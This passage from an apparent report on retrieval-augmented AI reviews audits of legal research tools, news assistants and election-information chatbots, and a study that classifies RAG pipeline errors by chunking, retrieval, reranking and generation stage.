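Better retrieval would probably help Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool more often retrieved useful sources but misinterpreted them. The percentages are rough because they are based on only about 35 hallucinated answers each for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI and about 67 for Westlaw.

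A safeguard may also have made some of Westlaw's errors harder to detect. The tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case marked as overruled. The doubtful claim would then stay in the answer without the citation that could alert a reader to the problem.

### News answers and their sources

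General-purpose assistants also cite sources that do not support their answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) organised among 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants and asked them to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers.

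| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Significant accuracy problems, meaning wrong facts or altered quotations, affected 20% of all answers. Sourcing problems included citations that did not support the claim, missing sources and statements about sources that a reader could not verify, so an answer can have a sourcing problem and still be true. Gemini strongly affected the overall sourcing figure, and the other three assistants averaged 18%.

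One of Gemini's answers had both kinds of problem. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed a claim to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The Radio France material came from a satirical programme and Gemini presented it as fact, so the answer would have been wrong even with a correct link.

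Sourcing aside, the assistants did worst on fast-moving or complicated stories. Journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Outdated information may explain some of the difference, but the grading did not separate outdated facts from other errors.

Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material probably made sourcing harder than it is for most users. The broadcasters also have an interest in how assistants treat their journalism. Even so, the BBC's results suggest that the assistants were improving, as the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37%.

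The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gives the 2025 figures.

The company Forum AI found similar faults in 2026 when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the answers with the most convincing-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors. Readers therefore cannot rely on a citation without opening it.

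### Voting information

Voting rules suit an audit because auditors can check most answers against official sources, and an old or misplaced date can keep someone from voting. The day before the American midterm elections of November 2026, McQue reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots and AI search products (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

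Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

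These figures do not show whether retrieval caused the errors. A wrong deadline could come from the model's training data, an old web page, a page about another place or a misreading of the right page. Anthropic objected that the researchers had tested Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the web version and found similar results.

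*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), by journalists at *The Washington Post*, describes more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the United States. The journalists traced one error, the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, to a small website that ChatGPT cited. The site had made the same mistake and labelled much of its content as AI-generated. A check for unsupported citations would have passed ChatGPT's answer because it matched its source. The error came from the collection, which for a chatbot with web search includes pages that anyone can publish.

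The published error rates for election answers vary widely, partly because the audits counted different things:

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| Study reported in *Time*, September 2026 | An incomplete or outdated answer about voting | Nearly a third |
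| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | An outdated or inaccurate answer about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | The wrong district, in guides that named one | 22% |

The September figure comes from Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*. Schaul and Duncan's 22% excludes the 48% of guides that named no district, so about 11% of all guides named a wrong one.

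States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reported a 0% error rate in its second test of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In the first round, in autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. The improvement may be real, but the second round covered three states instead of six. At least 79 of its 402 responses were also only lists of links, which contain few claims that can be wrong, because Google changed its format during the study. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, but the study did not count these omissions as errors.

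States United also cites a study commissioned by *The New York Times* that checked the sources behind Google's AI summaries on general subjects. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of answers cited sources that did not support them.

### Classifying errors by stage

Identifying which stage failed requires access to the whole pipeline. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built their own pipeline, which let them inspect the text at every step. It was modelled on systems used in industry but was not a deployed product. They asked it 3,108 questions in English about financial, legal and medical documents, and a language model judged 832 of the answers wrong.

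The classification has 16 types of error across four stages: chunking (splitting the documents), retrieval, reranking and generation. In one chunking error, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer referred only to "the country", because the split had separated it from the country's name, and the retriever ranked the chunk too low.

The researchers labelled 406 of the 832 answers by hand, confirmed that 377 were wrong and assigned each of these to the earliest stage that had failed. They also wrote a program that assigns the stage automatically:

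1. It checks how much of the labelled evidence reached the generator. If there was enough, it records a generation error.
2. If not, it checks whether the reranker discarded evidence that the search had found. If so, it records a reranking error.
3. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the question's key concepts appear in the pieces of text that contain the evidence. If some are missing, the program records a chunking error.
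4. It counts everything else as a retrieval error.

| Stage | Human labels, 377 errors | Program, same 377 errors | Program, all 832 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 20% | 22% | 29% |
| Retrieval | 43% | 34% | 31% |
| Reranking | 12% | 12% | 7% |
| Generation | 25% | 32% | 33% |

The researchers and the program both assigned most errors to stages before generation. The exact shares are less certain, because the two chose the same stage for only 57.8% of errors. Chance alone would produce about 28% agreement, given how often each used the four labels.

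Part of the disagreement probably comes from the order of the checks. If the search finds most of the evidence but misses a detail, a person looking for the earliest failure may label the case a retrieval error, while the program may count the evidence as sufficient and classify the case as a generation error. The program recorded generation errors in 40 of the 161 cases that the researchers had attributed to retrieval.

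Changing the pipeline gave a more practical test of the labels. Leung and colleagues split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths, retrieved more pieces and passed more of them to the generator. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 82.8%. By the program's count, chunking errors fell from 239 to 88, retrieval errors from 262 to 130 and reranking errors from 59 to 28. Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, perhaps because the generator misread some of the evidence it had not received before.

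The program classed 34 of the original 832 errors as invented content and 178 as misinterpretations of the retrieved text, like Westlaw's reading of the Second Life case. A check only for made-up facts or non-existent sources would miss most of these.

The share of each error type also depends on the documents. On a second dataset, which people had already divided into self-contained paragraphs, the program found no chunking errors. A developer can use the method to find a pipeline's weak points but should not expect the same percentages.

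Auditors of commercial products could do something similar if providers showed them the exact passages the model received. In a medical system, for example, clinicians could first judge whether the retrieved guidelines were enough to answer the question, then whether the answer followed them.

### The missing comparison with fine-tuned products

None of these audits compared a RAG product with a model fine-tuned on the same documents. Magesh and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 shows roughly what a general model could do without a legal database, but not how well a model trained on that database would have answered. Similar public audits of products that rely on fine-tuning for their facts seem to be rare, possibly because outsiders can check the sources a RAG product retrieves.

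This makes the evidence uneven. Most of the failures documented in real products involve systems that can search, while most of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from controlled tests with fixed collections. For instance, Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models chose the right option for more than 80% of multiple-choice questions about recent events. That score isn't comparable with Westlaw's 42% for open-ended legal answers with citations, because the fine-tuned models had been trained on the format of their test and never had to name a source.

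The grading can also favour RAG. Under Magesh and colleagues' rules, a correct answer without a citation is incomplete, so a fine-tuned model that answered every question correctly but cited nothing would have an accuracy of zero. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases from memory, and a fine-tuned model would have to do the same. Requiring citations makes sense for lawyers, who need the authority as well as the answer. A customer asking how long they have to return a kettle may care less about the citation, though the shop would still need some way to check the answer.
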